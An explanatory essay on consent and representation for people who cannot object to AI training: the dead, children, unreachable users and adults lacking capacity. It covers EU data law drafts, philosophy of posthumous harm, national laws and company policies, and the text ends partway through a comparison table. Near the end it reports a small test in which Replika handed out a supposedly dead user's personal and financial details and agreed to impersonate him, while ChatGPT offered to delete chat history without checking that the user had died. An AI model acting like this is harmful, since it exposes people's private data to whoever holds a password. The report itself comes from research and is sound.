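# Consent and representation for people who cannot object to AI training

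## Who cannot object to AI training, and why does it matter?

Developers of artificial intelligence build their models from very large collections of text, images and records, much of which is about identifiable people. Training uses this data to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), so the data shape what the model later produces. Developers often use the data without asking the people it describes. In Europe, many rely on an opt-out, a rule that lets them use a person's data unless that person says no. An opt-out works only for people who hear about the use, understand it and can respond. This excludes the dead, young children, some adults with dementia or a severe learning disability, and people who long ago lost touch with the service that holds their data.

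Everyone pictured in the Multiple Encounter Dataset, a small public collection of police photographs, is dead and so cannot object to its use. Watson's *Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)* reports that in December 2008 the FBI gave MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the US government, an extract of its files on people who had died. MITRE turned the photographs in those files into a test set for face recognition, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers for download. The first release covered 380 people. The second expanded the set to 518 people and 1,309 images, according to *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011). The dataset is meant to help the FBI and its partners refine their face-recognition tools and procedures, but any biometrics researcher may have it. Although it was designed for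 measuring how well a system works, a researcher could also train on it.

*NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)* (Curry, Founds and colleagues, 2009) explains that, to protect privacy, MITRE left out names and the circumstances of arrest, and painted over names visible in four of the images, one of them on a mechanic's shirt. MITRE kept each person's date of birth, sex, race, weight, and eye and hair colour. The paper does not describe anyone asking relatives for consent. MITRE included only people who had died, so nobody in the dataset could have refused.

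### How personal data reach a model

As with the police files, an institution may collect records for its own work and later pass them on for use in a dataset. Schools and hospitals hold far more such records. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of teachers' unions, points out that school records can reveal special educational needs, behaviour and family circumstances. Pupils had no real choice about providing this information.

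Most large language models are trained on text scraped from the web. Programs called crawlers follow links and copy the pages they find, and the developer then filters out duplicates and junk. The developer usually has no relationship with the people who appear on those pages and no contact details for them. Many of these people did not write the pages, such as the subjects of obituaries, school sports reports and parents' blogs.

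User accounts are the third source. A company that already holds years of posts and chats changes its terms, announces the change by email or in the app, and starts training on them. The company at least has contact details for these users, though those for an abandoned account may no longer reach anyone.

Timing matters so much because training mixes the effects of everyone's writing in the same parameters. To train a language model, a program takes a passage, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and changes the parameters slightly to make the right fragment more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. One person's forum posts change billions of parameters, as does every other document in the collection, so no single parameter stands for a particular person.

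A trained model mostly retains general patterns from its data, but it can also reproduce a phone number or a whole paragraph word for word, especially if the passage occurred many times in the data. Researchers call this memorisation. They use the term machine unlearning for methods that remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, which for a large model means paying most of the original cost again. Cheaper methods briefly continue the training in the opposite direction, so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted passage. Their success is hard to check, because a passage that no longer appears in answer to ordinary questions may still appear in answer to an unusual one. Filtering the model's output is cheaper still, but it leaves the parameters unchanged.

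The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft of changes to data protection law, says that developers should remove sensitive data, such as health information, that they find have ended up in a model by accident. If the model has memorised the data and removing them would mean re-engineering it, the developer may instead keep them from being disclosed or used to produce outputs. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary from ztfr.eu, concludes that for ordinary personal data, the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" after training. That is about right for the model that already exists, but a little too strong overall, since an objection can still keep the data out of the next model.

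### What the law makes of silence

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. It covers only living people and leaves data about the dead to national law. Developers who train on personal data can choose from three main kinds of permission, which differ most in what happens when a person says nothing.

Consent requires a clear act, such as ticking an empty box. Silence counts as refusal, so a developer who cannot reach someone has to leave that person's data out. This protects people who cannot answer, but it excludes them altogether unless someone else may consent for them. Requiring consent is also unworkable for anyone who scrapes the web, so consent plays a small part in training general-purpose models.

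A developer that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent may train on personal data until someone objects. It must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and judge that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Meta, for example, relied on this ground in German courts to defend training on users' public posts. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people only a limited right to object. They have to give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the developer may continue if it can show compelling reasons that override theirs.

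The balancing test is the one part of this arrangement that requires a developer to weigh the interests of a three-year-old or a missing user even if nobody complains. In practice, the test also partly depends on the opt-out. The Council's February draft lists factors to weigh, including the person's reasonable expectations, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. Some of these count against the developer, since most people, as ztfr.eu notes, do not expect their data to train a model. But a notice and an objection form count in the developer's favour for the whole dataset, including the data of everyone who will never see the form. A careful balancing would give these measures no weight for those people, though the draft does not require this.

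Under the GDPR, an organisation may reuse data for scientific research even if it collected them for something else, provided it adopts safeguards. People can object to research use on grounds of their particular situation, but not where the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. In that case, even people who are able to object may be unable to stop the use. The February draft would also relax the duty to inform people. Where telling them individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the researcher could instead publish the information in a way that reaches as many of them as possible. Private companies can qualify as researchers, but under the draft, declaring themselves researchers would not be enough.

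### The Digital Omnibus

The February draft is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its Article 88c would have explicitly named legitimate interests in the GDPR as a legal basis for AI training. *EU Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that developers would in return have had to let people object unconditionally, without giving reasons.

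In February the EU's data protection authorities called the article unnecessary, because developers can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases (EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises their opinion). In April the member states rejected it in the Council (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). By September it had returned as Article 88bis. ETUCE complained that this version had lost both the right to object and an exclusion for children that the Commission had included. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that some governments then pressed for the right to object, and that the negotiators added a reference to Article 21 in early October.

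The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. It would let developers use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report on the text, says that the balancing test stays and that the Article 21 right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. None of this is law yet. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to have its own position in February 2027, and that the final negotiations can start only then. Their outcome is uncertain. Ströbele Romero counts more than 1,500 amendments, and of the two members in charge, Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla wants real deregulation.

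Supporters value the legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), an analysis by a Brussels think tank, argues that doubt about the legal ground has held back European developers. noyb's *AI* (2026), from a privacy group, calls the change an expropriation. It says the permission would reach decades-old chats and posts and people who were never customers of any AI company. It also says companies' interests would automatically prevail. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which keeps the balancing test, although naming AI in the law may well tilt that test. noyb is more convincing on the right to object. Article 21 already covers training based on legitimate interests, so the new reference adds nothing in that case. The Commission's unconditional version would have given people more.

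Even the unconditional version of the right to object would have done little for people who cannot object. They depend on rules that apply without any action from them, either a strict balancing test or an exclusion like the one for children that ETUCE missed in the September draft.

### Four ways of being unable to object

It would be convenient to treat these people as one group, but their situations call for different remedies.

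The dead cannot be asked for consent, and better notice would not change that. Only what they said while alive, or someone else's decision, can substitute for their answer.

Children, especially young ones, are not yet competent to decide. Most will become competent as they grow up, but developers can train models on their data before then. A woman who objects on her eighteenth birthday can keep her school essays out of future models, but she has little hope of getting them out of one that a developer trained when she was eleven.

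Unreachable people are a different case because they could decide for themselves if asked. They may have changed their email address, emigrated, or never known that a page about them existed. The obstacle is the data holder's lack of information or the cost of a search, and the holder has some control over both. Appointing a proxy, someone entitled to decide for them, therefore seems worse than trying harder to find them.

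Some adults lack the capacity to decide whether to object to AI training because of dementia, brain injury or a learning disability. Capacity is usually a matter of degree. Someone who cannot weigh up AI training may still know clearly that she does not want strangers reading her letters. Many of these adults also held views earlier in life that a proxy could consult.

One person can fall into all of these categories over time. Imagine a man whose mother blogs about his childhood illness. As a student he posts on a forum for years, then forgets both the forum and the email address he used there. In old age he develops dementia, and later he dies. He could have objected only during part of his adult life, and then only to uses he knew about. A developer who scrapes the blog and the forum after his death collects data about him as a child and posts from an account he had forgotten, and he can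 no longer object to the use of either. Police photographs can also combine the categories. In the Multiple Encounter Dataset, 48 per cent of the images show people between 15 and 30, a range that includes minors. Another NIST collection of mug shots covered 1,573 people, 175 of them minors, and NIST kept it for decades until a journalist asked about it, according to Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18*.

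### Two meanings of representation

If people cannot speak for themselves, the natural proposal is for someone to represent them. Representing them can mean acting for them, as a parent, an attorney or a patients' organisation does. It can also mean including enough data about people like them in a dataset for a model to work well on them.

A group can be statistically well represented in a dataset without anyone acting on its behalf. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that photographs of Black people make up 47.5 per cent of the Multiple Encounter Dataset, against roughly 13 per cent of the US population. No one acted for the people in those photographs. Including them has some use. Founds and colleagues compared, by race and by gender, how often an automatic tool could locate facial features, which requires photographs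 of each group. A fairer tool might help living people, but the people in the photographs are dead and may not have wanted to help the FBI.

A representative who in earnest refuses on behalf of every child or every patient with dementia may also leave them with models that work poorly on children's speech or misinterpret the symptoms of dementia. CERRE counts reducing bias among the purposes for which the interests of developers and of the people in the data coincide. That is plausible for a group as a whole, but it does not settle whether a particular member would have agreed. A proxy deciding for that member may find that the good of the group conflicts with the member's own wishes.

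## Can a dead person be wronged by the use of their data?

The dead people in the FBI's photographs felt nothing when MITRE turned the photographs into a test set. If nothing can be bad for a person unless she feels it, the GDPR loses little by excluding the dead, and only their relatives have a complaint. Yet few people would accept that an executor may ignore a will because its author will never find out. Philosophers disagree about whether this objection is justified, and their arguments lead to different conclusions about AI training, leaked secrets and chatbots that imitate the dead.

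### Is anyone left to harm?

The classic argument for indifference comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*. He wanted to cure people of the fear of death, but his reasoning extends to whatever happens afterwards. It contains two arguments:

- Good and evil require awareness. Death ends all awareness. So nothing that happens after a person's death can be bad for that person.
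- A person has to exist to suffer a harm. The dead do not exist. So nobody can harm them.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, rejects the claim about awareness. If a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back, that is bad for him even if he never learns of it. Finding out would hurt because the betrayal was already bad. Nagel answers the second argument by saying that death is bad because it deprives a person of life, and that such a loss need not occur while the person is there to notice it. He imagines an intelligent man whom a brain injury leaves as contented as a well-fed infant. The patient does not mind his condition. People pity the man he was before the injury, who is gone. Nagel likewise calls breaking a deathbed promise "an injury to the dead man". An Epicurean can answer that the patient, unlike the dead man, is still there.

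George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg tried to explain who is injured when a dead person is wronged, and when the injury occurs. Feinberg at first suggested that an interest could outlive the person who had it, which leaves unclear whose interest it then is. By 1984 both had concluded that the injury is to the person as she was before death. Hauskeller (2017) reconstructs the argument in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. An event harms someone when it goes against her more important desires or interests. Suppose the philosopher George Berkeley's son, who died at 14, had a genetic condition that made an early death certain. Then Berkeley was unlucky while the boy was still healthy, whether or not Berkeley knew about the condition, and would have been unlucky even if he had died before his son.

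This seems to let the future change the past. Pitcher replied that the later event does not cause the earlier harm but makes it true that the harm was there. If the world had ended under Ronald Reagan's successor, Reagan would already have been the second-to-last president while he was in office. Hauskeller objects that this could be true in advance only if the future were fixed. But a prediction can be true without anything forcing it to come true. His other objection is harder to answer. He imagines an author whose masterpiece is lost after his death, rediscovered two centuries later when a hidden copy turns up, and forgotten again after a thousand years. On Pitcher's view, how well the author's life went depends on all of these events, so it is never finally settled.

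David Boonin defended posthumous harm at book length in *Dead Wrong* (2019). *David Boonin* (Timmerman 2022) lays out his argument, which starts with a man called Bob whose partner, Carol, is unfaithful. Bob never finds out, and his experience is the same as if she had been faithful. Boonin argues that if Carol still harms Bob, she does so by frustrating his desire for a faithful partner. People also have desires about what happens after they die, and later acts can frustrate those too. The painter Clyfford Still, for example, wanted his roughly 2,400 works kept in a single museum or else locked away for good. Boonin adds that the desire has to concern something relevant to the person's own life. The harm then gives others a moral reason not to cause it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

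The argument depends on the case of Bob. Feinberg had used a similar case, a libel that circulates far away and never affects its victim, and asked what difference it would make if the victim were dead. Ernest Partridge, replying in 1981, agreed that it would make none, but concluded that the libel harms neither a living victim nor a dead one. Feinberg's position and Partridge's are both consistent. Timmerman, who admires Boonin's book, seems right to expect that it will mainly persuade readers who already think that frustrating a desire is bad for the person who has it.

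### Wrong without harm

Someone who agrees with Partridge can still think there are limits on what the living may do. Hauskeller compares harming someone to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging someone to remembering them, which does not. On this view, a broken promise wrongs the dead without harming them. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, argues that a reader who thinks undiscovered infidelity is wrong only because it breaks a promise will still find strong reasons to keep promises to the dead. De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, also denies that anyone can harm the dead, strictly speaking, but holds that their dignity as past human beings gives the living duties to respect and protect them.

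Partridge grounded duties concerning the dead in the interests of the living, as Joan Callahan did a few years later. Alfred Nobel set up his prizes because he trusted later generations to honour his will. If they had diverted the money, even to hospitals, Nobel would have lost nothing, but everyone who makes a will would have had less reason to trust that it would be honoured. For Partridge, the duty holds even when a breach would go unnoticed, because he was asking which rules people should want to live under. But his account does not include any wrong to the dead themselves. If Nobel's heirs had ignored his will, most people would say that they had wronged Nobel, and only then worry about everyone else's wills.

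### Remains, control and residual personhood

Wills and reputations are the usual examples in this debate, but what people leave online may resemble a body more than a possession. Öhman and Floridi, in *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information*, call such data "informational bodies". Conti (2025), in *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age*, explains that, on this view, information about a person is part of who she is, so misusing it attacks her dignity. Öhman and Floridi began with a list of 57 firms that make money from the online remains of the dead. They argue that such firms have an incentive to alter those remains, and would regulate the firms on the model of the trade in human bodies. Conti notes that the model they chose is the International Council of Museums' code of ethics.

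The comparison between a dead person's data and their body has limits. Taking a body removes it from its grave, but a developer who copies a forum post leaves the original in place. Much data also concerns several people. Emails between two sisters, for example, cannot be the remains of just one of them. The comparison works best when somebody alters the data or uses it to make the dead person perform.

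Conti also describes the work of Buitelaar, a privacy scholar who starts from informational self-determination, a person's control over information about herself. Buitelaar argues that a person's privacy rights should continue in the digital double she leaves behind, to make up for the absence of a living person. This is a theory of postmortem privacy, meaning control over information about a person after her death. Its natural model is the will, which already lets people direct what happens to their property. Conti cites a survey in which 80 per cent of 1,766 respondents agreed that privacy is an aspect of human dignity, as evidence that people regard postmortem privacy as a matter of dignity. But respondents could agree with that statement, which does not mention the dead, and still believe that privacy ends at death.

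Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, apply the term "residual personhood" to griefbots, which are chatbots or avatars made from a dead person's data to imitate that person. They describe a griefbot as a posthumous extension of the self, to be cared for by the people entrusted with the person's memory and affairs. On this view, heirs rather than a platform should be able to revise, pause or retire it. Spitale and Germani give the idea one sentence and no separate argument. The idea is also hard to reconcile with their insistence that a griefbot is only a representation. If a griefbot were an extension of the person, retiring it would need a justification that taking down a portrait does not. Their demand that the person consent while alive is better supported, because it rests on autonomy, privacy and dignity.

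### Three uses of one woman's data

Imagine a woman who died in 2009. She left hundreds of posts on a gardening forum, and some emails to her sister about a child she had given up for adoption, which she wanted nobody else to know about. Years later a developer trains a language model on the posts, along with billions of other documents. Another developer trains on a leaked archive that includes the emails, and its model tells a stranger about the adoption. A third company sells a griefbot that speaks as her. Leaving aside any harm to her family, the accounts lead to these verdicts:

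| Account | Training on her posts | Revealing her secret | Speaking as her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | No harm to her | No harm to her | No harm to her |
| Nagel | Harm only if it betrays her trust | Harm | Harm if it misrepresents her |
| Pitcher, Feinberg and Boonin | Harm only if she wanted to prevent it | Harm | Harm only if she wanted to prevent it |
| Partridge | Wrong if it breaks a promise people rely on | Wrong | Wrong if people need assurance against it |
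| Öhman and Floridi | Wrong if solely for profit | Wrong | Wrong if it alters her remains for profit |
| Buitelaar | Depends on what her silence means | Wrong | Wrong without her permission |
| Residual personhood | No verdict | No verdict | Wrong unless her heirs control it |

The accounts disagree most about the forum posts. The posts barely change the model, but on Boonin's view that doesn't matter. If she strongly wanted to stay out of every training set, the developer frustrated that desire completely, and if she had no such desire, it did her no harm. Conti quotes a stricter rule from Öhman and Floridi, that nobody may use digital remains "solely as a means to an end". A developer that scrapes her posts for a commercial model seems to break this rule, but so does a company that keeps an old forum online for the advertising revenue, and few people would call that an affront to its dead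 members. The rule needs a further test of respect to distinguish training from keeping the forum online.

Buitelaar's approach would give a dead person the control she had while alive. For living Europeans, control over AI training is often only a right to object. She can no longer object, so whether her posts may be used depends on the default rule, or on whether someone else may object for her.

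In the case of the secret, the accounts differ mainly over when the wrong begins. If the developer finds that the model has memorised the emails and filters its output so that nobody ever sees them, her desire for secrecy is still satisfied, but she has already lost control of the emails because the developer has used them. Partridge would add that people confide in sisters and doctors on the understanding that they will remain discreet.

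A griefbot also produces sentences the dead woman never wrote. As Spitale and Germani point out, a person might be happy for her family to read her diary and still not want an AI to make new statements from it in her name. Nagel gives the example of a dead author whose works everyone comes to credit to his brother. A griefbot does the reverse and credits the dead woman with words that are not hers. Clearly labelling the words as AI-generated would deal with the deception, but she still would not have given permission.

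### Wishes she never formed

In 2009 hardly anyone had a view on language models. Internet users had given little thought even to the general question of what should happen to their data after death, according to a study that Öhman and Floridi cite, although most said they would prefer to have it destroyed. If harming someone means frustrating their desires, nobody can harm the woman by frustrating a desire she never had.

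If events after a person's death can harm her, as Pitcher and Feinberg argue, it seems hard to deny that events before she had any interests can harm her too. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* gives the example of an imaginary king who ruins the economy in 1900 and so causes Mrs White's laundromat to fail in 2020. The obvious reply is that an interest has to exist before anyone can thwart it, but the article answers that the person must then exist as well. Pitcher could say that the dead woman did exist when she had her interests, but that doesn't help with interests she never had.

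A wish can cover a technology without mentioning it. If a woman wanted nobody else to know about an adoption, her wish covers a chatbot as well as a gossiping neighbour. If she hated being misquoted, a careless griefbot would frustrate that desire too. A proxy may reasonably be guided by what she would have wanted if asked, a standard called substituted judgement, but ignoring that hypothetical wish frustrates no desire she actually had. Anyone who thinks the griefbot still wrongs her has to appeal to her dignity, or to something like Nagel's view that a person's lost possibilities count as well as her hopes. Nagel's example is a brain-injured patient, who may never have formed a wish about brain injury.

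### The claims of the living

What the dead wrote and did is also part of the common record. If they could veto its use, nobody could write an honest history of a dictator or a family firm. The dead also outnumber the living. De Baets puts their number at 100 billion, and Chan warns that if each of them counts, their claims could outweigh those of the living.

Boonin suggests weighing claims by the strength of the desires behind them. This helps with the forum posts, since most of the dead had weak or no desires about such things. Chan finds it inadequate for harder cases, such as the overflowing cemeteries of eighteenth-century Paris. The city moved the bones to the catacombs, where tourists now look at them. The dead would probably have objected, even though the living clearly benefited.

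Some of the dead would have wanted their data used. Boonin allows that later acts can benefit a dead person as well as harm her. A poet who longed for readers might have welcomed a place in a training set, and a patient who died of a rare disease may have hoped that her records would help the next one. A rule that excluded everyone who had not consented would frustrate these wishes too. Relatives can also have a medical stake. Bioethics Today's *Data of the dead participant* notes that a dead research participant's DNA may reveal something that affects the relatives' own health.

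The dead woman's secret also concerns her child, who is now an adult and may have a better claim to learn of the adoption than the woman had to hide it. That claim would justify telling the child, but not a chatbot telling a stranger. Similarly, historians and doctors can often learn what they need from the dead without exposing their secrets or attributing invented words to them.

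## What may developers do with the data of the dead?

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), excludes the data of the dead and leaves it to national law. The exclusion is in recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Where a state has made no rules on the data of the dead, a developer needs no legal ground under data protection law to train on it, and nobody inherits the dead person's right to object.

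### Why European protection stops at death

The reason is the legal status of the dead. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities, explained it in a 2007 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR. Data protection belongs to natural persons, and in civil law a human being is a natural person only from birth until death. This definition does not settle the dispute between Epicurus and his critics over whether the dead can be harmed.

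Data protection law can still cover information about a dead person if it is also about a living one. The Working Party gives the example of a dead woman, Gaia, who had haemophilia, a clotting disorder caused by a faulty gene on the X chromosome. A woman with the disease usually carries the fault on both of her X chromosomes, and her son inherits one of them, so her diagnosis reveals that he has it too. The law therefore still covers her diagnosis, but not details such as a broken wrist, which reveal nothing about him.

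An organisation may also not know which of the people in its files have died. The Working Party expected that organisations would often find it easier to apply the same rules to everyone than to separate the dead from the living. That is surely true of a developer that copies an old forum full of usernames. But extending an opt-out to the dead does little for them, because they cannot use it. They benefit most from measures that nobody has to request, such as a filter that removes phone numbers and diagnoses before training.

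Developers could do more to find out which of their account holders have died. France's statistics office publishes a monthly file of deaths, and a search engine built on it covers 27 million deaths since 1970, according to *Our Data After Us*, a 2025 report from CNIL, the French data protection authority. A company could check its account holders against that file, although many people share a name and the check would miss anyone who used a pseudonym.

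### What national laws add

In 2016, France gave people the right to leave directives about whether to keep, erase or pass on their data after they die (Article 85 of its data protection act). A specific directive goes to a single company, such as a social network, while a general directive covers all of a person's data. Parliament wanted certified third parties to hold the general directives and a central register to list them. The government never published the decrees required for the register, as Chatellier (2025) notes in *Post-mortem data*, an article from the CNIL's innovation lab. People can still leave a general directive with a notary, but a developer who wanted to respect these directives would have nowhere to look them up.

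If the dead person left no directive, French heirs may close the person's accounts and object to further processing of the data. This right to object is close to the one the person had while alive, and it has the same weakness, since heirs can object only to uses they have heard of.

Italy gives more people a say. Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo (2025) explain in *No Peace After Death?* that since 2018 three groups have been able to exercise a dead person's individual rights under the GDPR, including the right to object. They are people with an interest of their own, people the dead person appointed, and people with family reasons that deserve protection. In 2021 a widow in Milan relied on family reasons to get the photographs and videos in her husband's iCloud account for their two young daughters. But Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo complain that the law gives these people no power to authorise or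 refuse a use in advance. This is a serious gap for AI training, where a late objection achieves little. Medical researchers need not ask a dead patient's family at all, provided they take suitable measures to protect the patient's rights and interests.

Spanish heirs and relatives can see, correct and delete a dead person's data unless the person forbade it. Slovenia requires organisations to give the data to close relatives or heirs on request, with a similar exception. This rule lets a family obtain photographs, for example, but does not let them stop others from using those photographs. Sources disagree about Ireland. The CNIL reports that organisations there must keep dead people's data secure, while Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo list Ireland among the countries with no rule. An Irish family cannot object to training under either account.

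Denmark simply applies the GDPR for ten years after death. Estonia's *Personal Data Protection Act* (Riigikogu, 2023) requires the heirs' consent to use a dead person's data for ten years after death, or twenty if the person died as a minor. Any one heir can consent, so a son could license his mother's diaries over his sister's objections. Consent is unnecessary if the organisation has another legal basis, so a developer that relies on legitimate interests can use the data without asking the family. The University of Tartu tells its researchers that all data protection principles continue to apply during this period. If that is right, the developer must still balance its interests against the dead person's.

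Erdos (2021) compared European countries in *Dead Ringers?* and found that none protects the dead fully and indefinitely. In Italy, Portugal and Spain the time limit is implicit. Figueroa (2026) explains in *The Politics of Postmortem Privacy* that protection there ends once the people who could exercise it have died too. A time limit makes sense if the purpose is to spare the bereaved, and it helps historians. Time-limited protection does less to restrain developers, because a post that is still online when the protection ends is as easy to copy as it was before.

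Germany, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have added nothing about the dead to their data protection laws. The Dutch data protection authority urged parliament in December 2024 to look into the matter. In Germany, inheritance law fills part of the gap. After a train killed a fifteen-year-old girl, her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had been suicidal. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2018 that the account had passed to them. Facebook gave them a USB stick with a 14,000-page PDF, but the court ruled in 2020 that they had to be able to move around the account as their daughter had, though not post in it. It is unclear whether heirs may also change an account's settings, and so refuse training on its contents.

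### The United States

Allen and Rothman (2024) argue in *Postmortem Privacy* that privacy rights in the United States have never entirely ended at death, although American courts and scholars have repeated since the 1890s that they do. They find protection for the dead, or for their families, scattered through tort, constitutional, data protection and intellectual property law. For example, the widow of the basketball player Kobe Bryant sued successfully after photographs of his body at a crash scene reached the public, and some states have passed laws on digital replicas of dead performers.

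Like Partridge, Allen and Rothman think the best reasons to protect the dead come from the living. People care now about what will happen to them later, the bereaved care about those they have lost, and society has an interest in treating the dead with respect. Allen and Rothman think current law has its priorities backwards because it protects the dead mainly where a name or a face can earn money. They would protect everyone and let survivors limit commercial use, while leaving room for free speech. Commercial AI training looks like an obvious candidate for such limits. But existing protections mostly cover publicity, images and confidential records, and it is hard to see which of them would stop a developer from copying an ordinary person's public posts.

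Health records have the clearest rule. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect a patient's records for fifty years after death. The executor takes over the patient's power to authorise disclosure. A large exception covers research that uses only the records of dead people. A hospital may release these without asking the family or a review board if the researcher states that the research requires them. For living patients, the researcher would normally need their authorisation or a board's waiver. HIPAA defines research as work meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which may or may not include training a commercial model. HIPAA does not cover de-identified data, which are records stripped of names and other direct identifiers, whether the patient is alive or dead.

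For emails and other online accounts, American lawmakers have focused on who gets access after the owner dies. When Justin Ellsworth, a soldier, died in Iraq, Yahoo refused to let his family into his email account. A judge allowed the company to withhold the password but ordered it to give the family a copy of the emails. By the CNIL's count, some twenty states have given heirs access by default since 2005. Google and Facebook pushed for no access by default. In 2015 the Uniform Law Commission, a private body that drafts model laws for the states, produced a compromise that both companies endorsed. Under it, an executor can obtain a catalogue of the dead person's messages, but can read them only if the person agreed while alive or a court orders it. California has adopted a version of this law.

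These access laws determine what a family can get from a company, but they do not restrict what the company does with the messages. A platform could refuse to show a widow her husband's emails, citing his right to privacy, and still train on them if its terms allowed.

### Relatives with interests of their own

China lets close relatives consult, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data, unless the person arranged otherwise. Figueroa notes that Article 49 of China's data protection law requires relatives to act for their own lawful and legitimate interests. They are therefore not proxies for the dead person's wishes. Under that wording, a son might be able to delete his mother's chats because they embarrass him, even if she would have wanted to keep them. Argentina allows heirs to access the data but not correct it, while India lets people nominate someone in advance to exercise their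 rights.

The power to delete a dead person's records is not always welcome. Figueroa argues that in countries that have emerged from dictatorship or colonial rule, people may want to preserve and open up the records of the dead, because earlier regimes controlled the archives and silenced their victims. If a secret policeman's family erased his correspondence, they would remove evidence that other families need. France's directives and China's deletion right were designed for ordinary accounts and need an exception for such cases.

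### Copyright lasts much longer

If the dead person wrote the text, her heirs may have a stronger claim as copyright owners than as relatives. Copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death in Britain and the EU, and for most modern works in the United States. If a Danish novelist dies in December 2026, her heirs control her novels until the end of 2096, but the GDPR stops protecting her private life in 2036. *Privacy law and the dead a reappraisal part II* (2026) proposes that English law narrow this gap by developing a privacy right for the dead, modelled on copyright and medical confidentiality, which both already outlast the person.

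Copyright protects the work of professional writers, and usually also a forum post or an email that is long enough to show some originality. But it covers only the author's wording, so it gives her heirs no control over facts about her, or over an obituary, a police photograph or a hospital record that somebody else made.

Italian copyright law comes closer to protecting privacy. It forbids anyone to reproduce confidential letters and memoirs without the author's consent and, for letters, the recipient's as well. After the author's death the decision passes to the spouse and children, then to the parents, and then to more distant relatives. Italian data protection law gives no such power to refuse in advance. Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo point out that the people who hold this right may not be the ones who hold the dead person's data protection rights. A widow and a business partner could therefore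 make conflicting demands about the same emails.

EU law lets commercial developers copy published texts they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the owner has reserved the rights. Heirs who object therefore have to opt out, and they would often need to attach the opt-out to websites they do not run.

American heirs of published authors have done better, at least once. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, writers sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. The judge held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The money was for the piracy, not the training, and was owed to the owners of the rights. Copyright passes to heirs like other property,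 so a dead novelist's children could claim her share if they could show that they had inherited the rights. The settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration, so the heirs of people who wrote only forum posts and other messages online had nothing to claim.

### What companies offer the bereaved

Most families have no valuable copyrights and depend on what companies choose to provide. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) compares these arrangements. Google lets a close relative or representative ask it to close a dead user's account or release some of its data. Apple lets users name a legacy contact, who can open selected iCloud files with an access key and a death certificate. Meta's legacy contacts can manage a memorial page on Facebook, download what the person shared, and delete the account, but cannot read private messages. X will only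 deactivate the account, and Microsoft requires a court order before it releases anything.

Van Kempen and colleagues found no chatbot arrangements comparable to Google's and Meta's tools for dead users' accounts. OpenAI let users delete their chats and usually removed them within thirty days. It used people's content to improve its models unless they opted out. Anthropic kept deleted chats for up to thirty days. Both policies are written for a living user who can change a setting. Google and Meta also develop AI, but their tools for dead users' accounts do not necessarily cover training. Van Kempen and colleagues list no power for Meta's legacy contacts to refuse training on a dead friend's posts. A contact who wanted to keep the posts out of future models would probably have to delete the whole account, including the memorial.

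When Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 so that it could train on consumers' chats if they allowed it, it applied the change only to new or resumed chats. This rule protected some dead users without anyone acting for them. Someone who had already died could not start or resume a chat, so their old conversations stayed out of training unless a relative logged in and continued them. Other developers could easily adopt the same rule because it requires no proof of death or search for heirs.

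van Kempen and colleagues also questioned two chatbots directly. They opened three accounts each with ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, and gave each account an invented identity, including a fake credit card number. A day later they told the chatbots that the owner had died and made various requests. ChatGPT refused to reveal personal details or imitate the owner, and referred most requests to the company, but indicated that it could delete the history without checking that anyone had died. Replika gave out personal and financial information and agreed to play the dead friend.

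Six accounts is a very small sample, and a chatbot's description of its maker's procedures is poor evidence of what the company would do. The questioner was also logged in and could have read the old chats without asking. The test is more useful as a warning about relatives and former partners who know a password than as evidence about training.

Surveys in Israel and Britain, which Figueroa cites, found that most people want to control what happens to their data after death but that few use the tools available. Some who would like their families to have access prevent it by doing nothing. Better tools would help only those who used them, so the default for training on the data of people who made no choice matters more than the range of options.

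### One man in four places

Suppose a man died in January 2020, leaving a hospital record and ten years of public posts about model railways. His daughter is his only heir and his executor. He gave no instructions about his data. In December 2026, a developer wants to train a model on the posts and the record.

| Place | His posts | His health record |
|---|---|---|
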